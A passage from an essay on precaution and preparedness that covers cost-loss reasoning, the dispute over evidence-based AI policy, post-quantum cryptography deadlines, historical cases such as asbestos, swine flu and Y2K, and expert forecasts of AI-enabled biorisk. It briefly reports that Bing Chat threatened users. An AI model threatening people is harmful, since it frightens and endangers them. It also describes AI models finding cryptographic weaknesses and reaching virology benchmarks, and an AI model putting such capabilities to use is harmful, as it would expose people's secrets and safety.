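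Few measures prevent the whole loss, so the general rule needs one more term. Let C be the cost of a measure, L the loss if the harm happens, p the probability of the harm, and e the share of the loss that the measure would avoid. Without the measure, the average loss is p × L. With it, people pay C and still face an average loss of p × (1 − e) × L. The measure pays if the second total is smaller, which happens when

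C < p × e × L

The same rule gives a break-even probability, C ÷ (e × L), above which the measure is worth its cost. Take an imaginary technology that could cause a loss of $50 billion. A monitoring programme would avoid a fifth of that loss by giving early warning, and a ban would avoid four-fifths:

| Measure | Cost | Share of the loss avoided | Amount saved if the harm comes | Pays when the probability is above |
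|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $10 million | 20% | $10 billion | 0.1% |
| Ban | $5 billion | 80% | $40 billion | 12.5% |

To be worth its cost, the ban needs a probability of harm 125 times higher than monitoring does. If one expert puts the chance of harm at 1% and another puts it at 10%, on these figures both should support monitoring and oppose the ban. At 1%, monitoring costs $10 million and saves an average of $100 million, while the ban costs $5 billion and saves an average of $400 million.

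A measure can pass the test without being the best choice. At a probability of 15%, the ban has an average net gain of $1 billion, but monitoring alone gains $1.49 billion. If a government can choose only one, the ban becomes the better choice when the probability reaches about 16.6%.

The figure for monitoring holds only if somebody acts on the warning. If officials would ignore it half the time, monitoring avoids only 10% of the loss on average, and the break-even point doubles to 0.2%. If hidden costs instead made monitoring ten times as expensive as planned, the break-even point would rise to 1%. Cheap measures have much more room for such errors than expensive ones.

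### Where the rule fails

The rule needs a probability, but for an unprecedented harm nobody may have an estimate that others would accept. This is a serious problem for the ban, because sensible people could disagree about whether the chance is above 12.5%, but less of a problem for monitoring, where they need only agree that it is above 0.1%.

Some philosophers propose rules that need no probabilities. The best known is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcome is a loss of $50 billion if the government does nothing, just over $40 billion with monitoring, and $15 billion with the ban. A government following maximin would choose the ban, even if the chance of harm were one in a billion.

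The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts that maximin is unreasonable as a general rule. He would use it only when probabilities are unavailable or very unreliable, people care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options have realistic outcomes that are unacceptable. Steel objects that decisions meeting these conditions are so easy that many rival rules agree about them, and that they offer little guidance for harder ones. Decisions about general-purpose AI are harder, because many people care a great deal about the medicines and income they would give up by choosing the safe option.

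Even a reliable probability is less useful for deciding about a single event than about a repeated one. An orchard owner faces frost every year, so the costs and savings even out. A society that suffers a large enough catastrophe may have no chance to make up the loss, so it has a reason to spend more on protection than the rule suggests.

The rule also treats every loss as something money could make good, but nobody can compensate the dead or bring back an extinct species. The calculation leaves out who bears the costs and who bears the damage. If a company pays for all the testing of its product while the public would bear most of the damage, the company may calculate that testing is not worth the money.

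Comparing a measure's cost with the expected loss it prevents works worst for tiny probabilities of vast losses. Suppose someone describes a disaster costing $1,000 trillion, several times the world's annual output, and gives it a one in a million chance. The expected loss is $1 billion, so a measure that prevents a tenth of it is worth taking at any cost below $100 million. If the measure costs more, the person can still justify it by describing a worse disaster. The result then depends almost entirely on two invented numbers, the probability and the size of the loss.

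There is no agreed solution. Ignoring every risk below some small probability would mean ignoring real dangers, and the economist Alan Randall argues that officials already neglect unlikely catastrophes in favour of more probable events. It helps to insist on a credible explanation of how the harm could happen before multiplying its probability by its severity, and to ask whether the precaution could itself cause a disaster of similar size. Beyond that, people have to use judgement, and they should say so.

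### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Governments now face all these difficulties with AI. According to the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which gave the evidence dilemma its name, waiting could even make protection impossible if the technology advances suddenly. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues write that acting too early risks "entrenching ineffective interventions". They recommend no particular policy, as might be expected in a report that took advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries.

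Several politicians, academics and investors have argued for waiting. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, saying that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from such models. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence are meaningless because there is no past data to check them against. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new kind of regulation until people understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

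The most careful version came from seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". That seems reasonable for bans and other costly measures. In the imaginary example, a government that banned the technology because of a 15% guess that nobody could check would be spending $5 billion of other people's money with very little evidence to justify it. The statement leaves open what to do about cheaper measures.

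Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of evidence makes it harder to obtain evidence. They also think the existing evidence is biased, partly because companies disclose what suits them. For example, after users reported in 2023 that Microsoft's Bing Chat had threatened people, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the causes. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because the documents could later turn up in court. Harms that spread through society are also harder to study than a model's score on a test, and a survey of 100 influential machine learning papers found far more interest in performance than in users' rights.

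Casper and colleagues then distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, just as a ban on an ingredient limits a food company. Process regulation limits how they go about it, just as a food company must print nutrition facts on its labels. Poor understanding of a risk can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to introduce process regulation, because governments come to understand the risk through process regulation.

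They list fifteen process measures, including a public institute that studies AI risks, a register of the most advanced models, reports of serious incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of the fifteen fully in place and parts of five more. Britain and the United States each had one, a government AI institute.

They expect two complaints. The first is that the rules would be a burden, and they reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. The second is that reporting rules lead to stricter ones, and they reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. The second answer is better, because a promise by three very large companies is little evidence of the burden on a small one. But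 reports produce no knowledge unless a public body has people able to read and check them.

Their comparison with the tobacco industry is less convincing. They print old statements from the tobacco and climate debates beside a 2024 letter on AI and invite readers to guess which is which. The statements are strikingly similar, but tobacco companies had evidence that smoking was dangerous and worked to discredit it, and nobody has shown that AI companies hold comparable proof of a coming catastrophe. They also complain that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that the researchers' article did not list. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the article's argument is wrong.

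After the veto, Newsom asked three prominent academics to advise California. In the resulting document, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took a position between the two sides. They keep the idea of marginal risk, but reject the view that only observed harm counts as evidence. They write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive harm. They also count simulations, deliberate attempts to make a system fail and comparisons with past technologies as evidence.

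Bommasani and colleagues also think that the opportunity to act can pass. Their example is the internet, whose designers built it for a small community of users who trusted one another. By the 1970s researchers were warning about computer security. In 1988 a student's program, meant only to count the machines on the network, spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Security remained weak as the network became commercial, and by then its basic design was hard to change. Bommasani and colleagues argue that inaction would have extremely serious consequences if the most extreme fears about AI were correct, though they don't claim that those fears are correct.

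The California document's recommendations are close to what Casper and colleagues want: public information about models, independent testing, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm. Bommasani was a lead writer of the document and one of the seventeen who asked for a high standard of evidence. The two positions are compatible, since rules that produce information don't commit a government to much. Much of the apparent disagreement was about which measures people meant by "regulation".

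People still disagree about how much evidence should be required before restricting a technology, and AI companies have already had to decide. In May 2025, eight months after the veto of SB 1047, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model might significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass casualties. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies made similar decisions that year. None had proof that a model had helped anyone build such a weapon. They acted because they could not rule out the risk, a much weaker standard of evidence than many opponents of SB 1047 had asked for.

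A company that chooses this standard for itself can also abandon it, and most such safety measures were still voluntary at the start of 2026. For a legislature, "cannot exclude it" is a risky standard to apply to every restriction, because the less a product has been tested, the easier the standard is to meet. The standard is more defensible when the harm would be enormous, the restriction is narrow, and the restriction could be lifted after further testing.

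### From watching to banning

Sunstein suggests matching the strength of the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might support more research, somewhat stronger evidence might support telling the public, and still stronger evidence might support controls. Applied to a new technology, the idea gives a ladder of five rungs:

| Rung | Typical measures | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
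| Watch | Follow the research, record accidents, require developers to report basic facts | A credible account of how serious harm could happen |
| Plan | Write emergency plans, hold exercises, settle who would be in charge | The same account, in enough detail to describe the emergency |
| Build capacity | Hire specialists, fund tests and countermeasures, create legal powers | Signs that the dangerous ability is getting closer, or that protection would take years to put in place |
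| Restrict | Require safeguards or licences, limit who has access | Tests or incidents suggesting that the harm is feasible, and reason to think the restriction would work |
| Ban | Prohibit the activity | Strong evidence of severe harm that milder measures would not contain |

The three lower rungs are foresight and preparedness, and the upper two are precaution. Some measures on the lower rungs would be useful even if the feared harm never came.

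How strong a response should be depends on more than the amount of evidence. Randall states the general principle that people should use a stronger remedy if there is strong enough evidence of a serious enough threat. A worse threat can make up for thinner evidence, and so can a less burdensome remedy. The proposal that nobody should create mirror bacteria calls for the strongest remedy, a ban, despite relying on extrapolation, because the harm could be irreversible and a ban would sacrifice little. An equally early ban on general-purpose AI would sacrifice far more, since people already use it for so many things.

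Randall also argues that people should accept a lower standard of evidence for a remedy that is likely to produce more evidence. This is the strongest reason to start with incident reports and tests, which help a government judge whether to go further and may show that it should stop. They are also useful after a restriction is in force, because a government that has never monitored an activity will find it hard to tell whether people are obeying a ban on it.

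## When preparation has to start

When a government has good reason to prepare for a harm, the time to begin depends on when the harm is likely to arrive and on the lead time of the protection, meaning how long it takes to put in place. A town can lay sandbags after a flood warning, but it has to start building a sea wall years before the storm.

The threat quantum computers pose to encryption is a good example, because cryptographers have known about it since 1994 and much of the preparation has been public.

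### Codes that a future machine could break

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers use public-key cryptography to agree on a key, even though strangers may be listening. Public-key cryptography depends on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the most widely used systems, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but an ordinary computer would need far longer than anyone could wait to recover the primes from their product. Digital signatures, which let a phone check that a software update came from its maker, mostly rely on the same kind of mathematics.

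In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, published a method by which a quantum computer could quickly find the prime factors of a large number. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations that are impractical on ordinary computers. A large enough one could break RSA and the other public-key codes in wide use. Publicly known quantum computers are still too small to do this, according to the University of Waterloo's *What is quantum-safe security?*.

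Encrypted messages are at risk even before anyone builds a quantum computer that can break today's encryption, because a spy can record them now and read them years later. The US National Security Agency, NSA (2026), says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to do this. The risk is minor for a card payment but serious for an informant's name or a weapon design. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* points out that a bank customer can change a stolen password but not a stolen fingerprint.

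Signatures are less urgent, since a forger gains nothing until the machine is running. The exception is equipment that has the signature check built into its hardware, because the check may be impossible to change later. A pump controller bought today to last twenty years could still be accepting the old signatures when somebody learns to forge them.

### Mosca's inequality

The Canadian cryptographer Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations must replace their codes before a large quantum computer exists, and sooner still if they have long-lasting secrets. The security company Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?* gives the argument as an inequality. There is a problem if

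x + y > z

where x is how long the secrets must stay safe, y is how long it takes to replace the codes, and z is the time until the machine exists.

Suppose a health service must keep its records secret for 10 years, needs 8 years to replace its codes, and expects a machine that can break the current ones in 15 years. If the service starts today, it finishes in year 8. A record sent just before then must stay secret for 10 more years, until year 18, which is three years after the machine arrives. Records sent in the first five years are safe because they no longer need to be secret by year 15, but those sent between years 5 and 8 are exposed.

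If the service waited 7 years to start because the work takes 8 years and 15 are available, it would finish just as the machine arrived. Ten years' worth of records would then be exposed, instead of the three if it started now. To avoid any exposure, it would have had to start three years ago. It can still reduce the damage by finishing faster or by first protecting the records that must stay secret longest.

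Nobody knows z, so in practice the inequality gives a probability of being late instead of a yes or no. In April 2015 Mosca estimated a one in seven chance that a quantum computer would break some fundamental public-key code by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031. If the health service had started that month, it would have needed the old codes to hold until 2033, so on those odds it had at least an even chance of being too late. An organisation with the same 8 years of work, but with information that had to stay secret for only 3 years, would have needed the codes to hold until 2026 and had a one in seven chance of being late.

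An average date can be misleading. Suppose the health service thinks the machine is equally likely to arrive in 10, 20 or 30 years:

| Machine arrives in | Time to spare | Records exposed if work starts now | Records exposed if work starts in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | None: 8 years late | 8 years' worth | 10 years' worth |
| 20 years | 2 years | None | None |
| 30 years | 12 years | None | None |

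There is a one in three chance that the service is already eight years late, even though the average of 20 years would leave it two years to spare. By the cost-loss rule, it should start now if that chance, multiplied by the damage from two more years of exposed records, exceeds the extra cost of starting early. Starting too early wastes some money, but re-encrypting a message cannot protect a copy that a spy already has, so it is sensible to plan for an early but credible date.

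### From Shor's method to the deadlines

The first organised effort to replace the codes began twenty-two years after Shor's discovery. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers to propose new ones, based on problems that should be hard for both ordinary and quantum computers. NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2017) lists five conferences on the proposals between April 2018 and April 2024. Several proposals failed under attack, including SIKE, which a laptop could break in an hour.

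NIST published its first three post-quantum cryptography standards in August 2024. ML-KEM is used to agree on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are used for signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, while SLH-DSA uses different mathematics. Choosing the algorithms had taken eight years, and most organisations could not begin replacing their old ones until the choice was made.

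In 2022 the US government had set 2035 as its target for finishing the change. In June 2026 President Donald Trump brought the date forward by four to five years for the most important federal systems, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. These were the main deadlines in early December 2026:

| Who | What they should do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers for US national security systems | Buy only quantum-resistant equipment | From 1 January 2027 |
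| US federal agencies, for their most important systems | Change how computers agree keys | By the end of 2030 |
| US federal agencies, for their most important systems | Change digital signatures | By the end of 2031 |
| British organisations, under official guidance | Finish planning, then move priority systems, then everything | 2028, 2031 and 2035 |

The two federal deadlines come from the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), and the purchasing deadline from the Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. An agency that meets its deadline may still be too late to protect its secrets. If it changes its key agreement at the end of 2030 and its secrets must last ten years, the old codes have to hold until the end of 2040. A machine able to break them at the end of 2035 would expose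 five years of messages that still had to be secret.

These dates may soon change again. In October 2026, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's approach to the transition. Six weeks later, NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" it. Biometric Update reports that NIST will publish a faster timetable for retiring the old codes but has not yet given the dates.

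### What AI did to the preparation

AI was the main reason for the hurry. NIST had asked for more signature schemes in 2022, and by mid-2026 one candidate, HAWK, had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had found the attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the researcher supervising the model was not an expert in lattice codes and mostly helped with project management.

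The attack exploits a hidden symmetry in the lattice that HAWK uses, and effectively halves the strength of its keys. Experts had thought that breaking the smallest version would take about 2<sup>64</sup> steps, but the new attack takes about 2<sup>38</sup>, some 67 million times fewer. The attack still could not break larger versions in practice, but restoring their intended strength would have meant doubling the size of the keys, and HAWK would have lost much of its appeal. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

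Nobody was using HAWK, so the attack harmed no one, and public review is meant to find such flaws. The cryptographer Matthew Green argued, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is choosing new ones. His argument holds for a candidate like HAWK but is less reassuring for codes already in use.

On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum method for solving certain lattice problems, including some related to those that the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards rely on. An independent panel of 21 cryptographers found that, at the sizes the standards use, the method would need more computing power than known attacks. The panel accepted that later improvements could change this.

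In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the older cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the codes or publish their methods. They said that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's new standards or pose an immediate threat to the public.

The old codes could therefore fail because somebody builds a quantum computer or because somebody finds a better mathematical attack, and z is the time until the earlier of the two. American agencies could say in the same week that there was no immediate, widespread threat and that organisations should start replacing their codes at once, because the danger may be years away and x + y longer still. Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam told ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that the agencies were "answering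 different questions". ITPro also cites an estimate that only 27% of companies will have the necessary protection in time.

If x + y is too long, a government can try to shorten y by speeding up the replacement, or to lengthen z by delaying the attack. The United States seems to have tried both. VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the agency had been working behind the scenes to slow AI down. Anthropic and OpenAI had already argued in their joint statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the HAWK attack supports it, because if a model and $100,000 were enough, any laboratory with a comparable model could do similar work.

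Shortening y is the safer approach because it doesn't depend on what rivals do. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish replacing their own codes several years from now, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Lead time evidently depends partly on how much an organisation is willing to spend and disrupt. But a hospital that has to wait for its suppliers can't move as quickly as an AI company with its own engineers.

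### Comparing lead time with warning

The general rule is to compare each measure's lead time with the expected warning, which is the time between a sign clear enough to act on and the harm itself. If a measure takes six months and the sign would come two years ahead, a government can wait and use the time to learn more. If the measure takes eight years and the sign would come five years ahead, a government that waits will finish three years late. Waiting is worse with encryption, because the harm extends to messages sent earlier. If the health service waited for such a sign, thirteen years' worth of its records would be exposed.

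The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* explains that cryptographic codes take many years to replace. Most other failures in computer security can be fixed sooner, since a company can dismiss a corrupt employee, remove malware or patch a faulty program once it finds the problem.

Measures against the same danger can also have very different lead times. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports the NSA's advice that changing the settings on web servers often reduces the risk immediately. Replacing equipment with the old codes built in may take decades if owners wait for it to wear out. Purchasing rules therefore need to change early, even if a government doubts that a quantum computer able to break those codes is close, because every new device that uses them adds to the replacement work.

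Starting a long measure early need not cost much at first. The June 2026 order gave each federal agency 30 days to name an official responsible for the change and required NIST to finish a trial on some of its own systems by the end of 2027. Listing where an organisation uses encryption is a low-regret measure, because the list will be useful whichever code fails next.

### Unknown dates and early mistakes

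The end date may be unknowable. The University of Waterloo warns that quantum computing could advance very rapidly, and that some adversaries might keep their progress secret until it was too late for everyone else. Forecasters have often misjudged the pace of AI too. If there might be no warning, the rule always favours starting now on any preparation with a long lead time. A government should therefore apply it only to credible harms and to protection worth its cost.

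Starting early can also mean adopting a protection before experts have tested it thoroughly. An organisation that had switched to SIKE alone would have replaced codes that no existing machine was known to break with one that a laptop could break. NIST's eight-year review delayed every organisation's switch, but it also kept SIKE out of the standards.

An organisation can reduce this risk by using an old code and a new one together, so that an attacker has to break both. Some browsers and cloud companies already do this when two computers agree on an encryption key. The panel that assessed Anthropic's lattice method also recommended combining codes that rely on different mathematics. The NSA wants organisations to buy equipment with enough spare memory and processing power to run future codes, so that they can replace a failed code without replacing the equipment. In *NSA urges faster move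 to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) calls this flexibility a better measure of readiness than faith in any single code.

The possibility of a mistake is a weak reason to stop switching to the new codes. Daniele Micciancio, a cryptographer at the University of California, San Diego, pointed out that companies that stopped would remain on codes such as RSA, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than it would need to break the new ones.

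## How often warnings about technologies have been right

Most warnings about technologies are based on weaker evidence than Shor's warning about encryption, which was based on mathematics that other mathematicians could check. The case for preparing early therefore depends partly on how often such warnings have been right.

Warnings can go wrong in two ways. A missed harm, or false negative, is a real danger that people ignored or never noticed. A false alarm, or false positive, is a reaction to a danger that did not exist. A fair record has to include both, since anyone can avoid missed harms by warning about everything, or avoid false alarms by never warning. Nobody keeps a register of past warnings, so the evidence comes from collections of cases and, more recently, from forecasts that researchers have checked against results.

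### Early warnings that changed little

The best-known collection of case studies comes from the European Environment Agency, whose *Twelve late lessons* (2001) summarizes the first 14. Each study covers when the first credible scientific warning appeared and what regulators did about it. In many of them, effective action came years or decades after the warning, and in some it took more than a century.

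Warnings about asbestos have one of the longest histories. *Asbestos* (Gee and Greenberg, 2001) begins the British story in 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of the country's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. Under a microscope the particles looked sharp and jagged, like glass. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with diseased lungs. The man said ten people had been working in his room when he started, and he was the only one still alive.

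In 1906 the London doctor Montague Murray told a government inquiry about an asbestos worker who said nine of his colleagues had died, but added that factories now took more trouble over dust. Nobody checked the man's story, and the inquiry did not list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. That year a French inspector reported some 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. By 1918 insurance companies in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

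The British government finally surveyed 363 asbestos workers, and in 1930 its inspectors reported that 66% of those employed for 20 years or more had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Nobody employed for less than four years had it. Dust regulations followed in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and inspectors had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968.

In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that long-serving workers at one asbestos factory had ten times the expected rate of lung cancer, a finding the company's directors had tried to suppress. Five years later doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year. Of 47 patients, 45 had been exposed to asbestos, some of them as children playing on waste dumps. On average, the disease appeared about 40 years after exposure. Britain adopted a complete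 ban in 1998, a century after Deane's report.

Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate that asbestos could kill 250,000 to 400,000 people in the European Union over the following 35 years. They also cite a Dutch calculation that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 of its 52,600 expected victims. That calculation comes from a study for Greenpeace, so the exact figures may be off, but the long delay plainly led to many deaths.

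The delay over asbestos lasted partly because the diseases it causes take so long to appear. Dust levels were falling for most of the century, so whenever a study showed that workers were dying, a manager could answer that they had breathed the dust of twenty years earlier and that conditions were now safe. Nobody could disprove this for another twenty years. Murray had made much the same argument about improved conditions in 1906.

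Not all historians accept that the authorities were negligent. *Too little too late* (Bartrip, 1998) argues that there were only isolated references to the danger and no compelling medical evidence before the late 1920s, so critics who blame earlier officials are relying on hindsight. This is a good defence of not banning asbestos in 1906, but a weaker defence of not investigating nine reported deaths in one room, especially as Deane had already suggested the kind of mortality statistics that would settle the question.

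Some harms came without any warning. Until 1974 no scientist had suggested that the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans could damage the ozone layer. Doctors prescribed the synthetic hormone DES to women without suspecting that it would harm the next generation. Case studies of ignored warnings leave out such harms, but a society has to withstand them too.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

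While preparing its first volume, the agency asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none it considered suitable. Critics of precaution thought there were many such examples. According to Cambridge Network, they see the precautionary principle as a blunt instrument that kills new technologies.

Hansen and Tickner examined the critics' examples in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), written for the agency's second volume. They searched books, articles and websites for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from four works.

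To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. A government must have taken regulatory action against the suspected danger, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the danger did not exist. Hansen and Tickner relied first on reviews by international scientific bodies, then on national ones, then on the research literature. They sorted the 88 cases as follows:

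| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| People raised an alarm, but no government acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics had considered only part of the danger | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
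| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

One of the four false alarms was about corn leaf blight. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided on extra planting because it expected this crop disease to destroy much of the harvest, as it had the year before. The blight returned but did much less damage. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that it does not do so in people. American regulators also held back food irradiation, which kills bacteria with radiation, long after most scientists thought it safe for consumers.

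The fourth false alarm was the most expensive. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new influenza virus, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Some scientists believed that major epidemics came every eleven years, which made the next one due in 1977. Others thought that the deadliest strains came back after sixty or seventy years, which also suggested that one was due around then. President Gerald Ford obtained $135 million to produce vaccine for the whole population.

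An adviser had suggested making the swine flu vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the committee never discussed this openly. Some of its members thought that distribution would take too long once people were falling ill. About 40 million Americans had been vaccinated when officials suspended the programme in December. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, occurred in about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million among everyone else. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere that winter. Lawsuits probably cost the government about as much as the programme itself.

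Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate was defensible on the evidence available, and they are probably right about producing the vaccine. But injecting it was a separate decision. If the vaccine had been stored and the epidemic never came, most of the same money would have been wasted, but nobody would have had side effects.

### What the 88 cases can show

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are few compared with missed harms, and that fear of them should not delay justified precautions. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that most of the examples of false alarms critics had published were bad ones. Those examples are not a sample of all warnings, because a case was likely to appear in a critic's book if it was famous and the government's action was visible. The books would probably miss a useful product that a company quietly dropped after an unfounded scare,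 or an invention that nobody developed because investors expected trouble.

The standard of proof also keeps the count of false alarms low. Showing that something is harmless is very hard, and the international cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer. Most of the 32 unsettled cases may therefore never be counted as false alarms, even if there is no danger. Excluding all the unsettled cases leaves 28 real dangers and 4 false alarms, or one false alarm in eight.

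The proportion of false alarms rises if the count includes mistaken warnings that did not lead to regulation. No government withdrew the MMR vaccine, for example, but vaccination rates in Britain fell after a study of 12 children suggested a link with autism. Most of the study's authors later withdrew their support for that interpretation. If all eleven alarms that led to no regulation were mistaken, 15 of the 43 cases would be false alarms, a little over a third. But some of the eleven were correct, including the warning about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

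No one has counted missed harms in the same way, so a comparison isn't possible. The agency's editors looked for cases in which people acted too late. Hansen also co-edited the second volume. He and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might class some cases differently, and they printed the full list so that others could repeat the work. A sceptical reader might dispute their classification of monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that they call a real risk but the US Food and Drug Administration considers generally safe.

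Counting cases cannot settle Sunstein's objection that precautions carry risks of their own. John Graham, a risk specialist, argued that this had happened with nuclear power, because fear after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident made the United States depend on fossil fuels, which then became a reason for further precautions. Hansen and Tickner reply that the industry was already declining because of its costs. By late 1975, electricity companies had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants. This weakens Graham's example but not Sunstein's general objection.

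Hansen and Tickner also suggest that governments can quickly correct a false alarm. The influenza programme lasted less than a year, but correction took much longer for food irradiation. Regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and did not begin approving more foods until the early 1980s.

### The Year 2000 bug and the preparedness paradox

The 88 warnings don't include the Year 2000 computer bug. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the agency named it as a possible false alarm for later study. The warning is hard to judge because so many people acted on it. When preparation prevents harm, people may conclude that there was never anything to prepare for, a problem known as the preparedness paradox.

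Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so 1968 became 68. In 2000 a program might read 00 as 1900 and then miscalculate ages, interest or delivery dates, or stop working. By the late 1990s people feared simultaneous failures in banks, power grids, hospitals and air traffic control. Governments and companies worldwide spent an estimated several hundred billion dollars finding and repairing the faults or replacing old equipment.

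Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, though some of the failures were serious. For a few days the United States could not use a system that processed spy satellite data. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome screening results. These errors confirm that the date fault was real, but they don't show how bad things would have been without the repairs.

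Nobody could observe what would have happened without repairs for the Y2K bug, so sceptics looked at countries and organisations that had done less. Italy, Russia and South Korea were widely thought to have done far less than the United States or Britain, and they had few serious failures. Many small American businesses and schools also did little and had no great trouble. If the most alarming predictions had been right, these groups should have fared visibly worse.

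Comparing countries that spent heavily on Year 2000 repairs with those that spent little suggests that much of the later checking was unnecessary. It doesn't show that a large bank could safely have left its old programs alone, because the countries differed in more than their spending. Some of the low-spending countries depended less on old computer systems. Software companies corrected their products for customers everywhere, so even a country that spent nothing benefited. Countries that started late could also learn from others which equipment needed no attention.

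Engineers could check warnings about the year 2000 bug more directly by copying an unrepaired program, setting the clock forward to 2000 and seeing whether it failed. Such a test could show that a repair had prevented a real fault, but not that the fault would have caused a disaster, since staff might have noticed and corrected it within a day. The worst predictions seem to have gone wrong by assuming that faults would lead to disasters. An organisation that wants to judge its preparations afterwards should keep the results of such tests, because there may be no other evidence once the date has passed.

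### Forecasting epidemics that AI might help cause

Another problem with old cases is that everyone judging them knows how they ended. Forecasts written down in advance avoid this problem. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) collected such forecasts about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. They recruited 46 experts in biology and biological security, and 22 generalist forecasters with a strong record of predicting political events.

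The participants estimated the chance that people would deliberately or accidentally cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%. The participants then repeated the estimate for thirteen hypothetical advances in AI. If AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting virus experiments, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%. The generalists gave similar answers.

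Raising the yearly chance of at least 100,000 deaths by 1.2 percentage points adds an average of at least 1,200 deaths a year. Most years would have no additional deaths, and a few would have a catastrophe.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. Within months of the survey, the researchers and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, AI had probably also reached another of the thirteen levels, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

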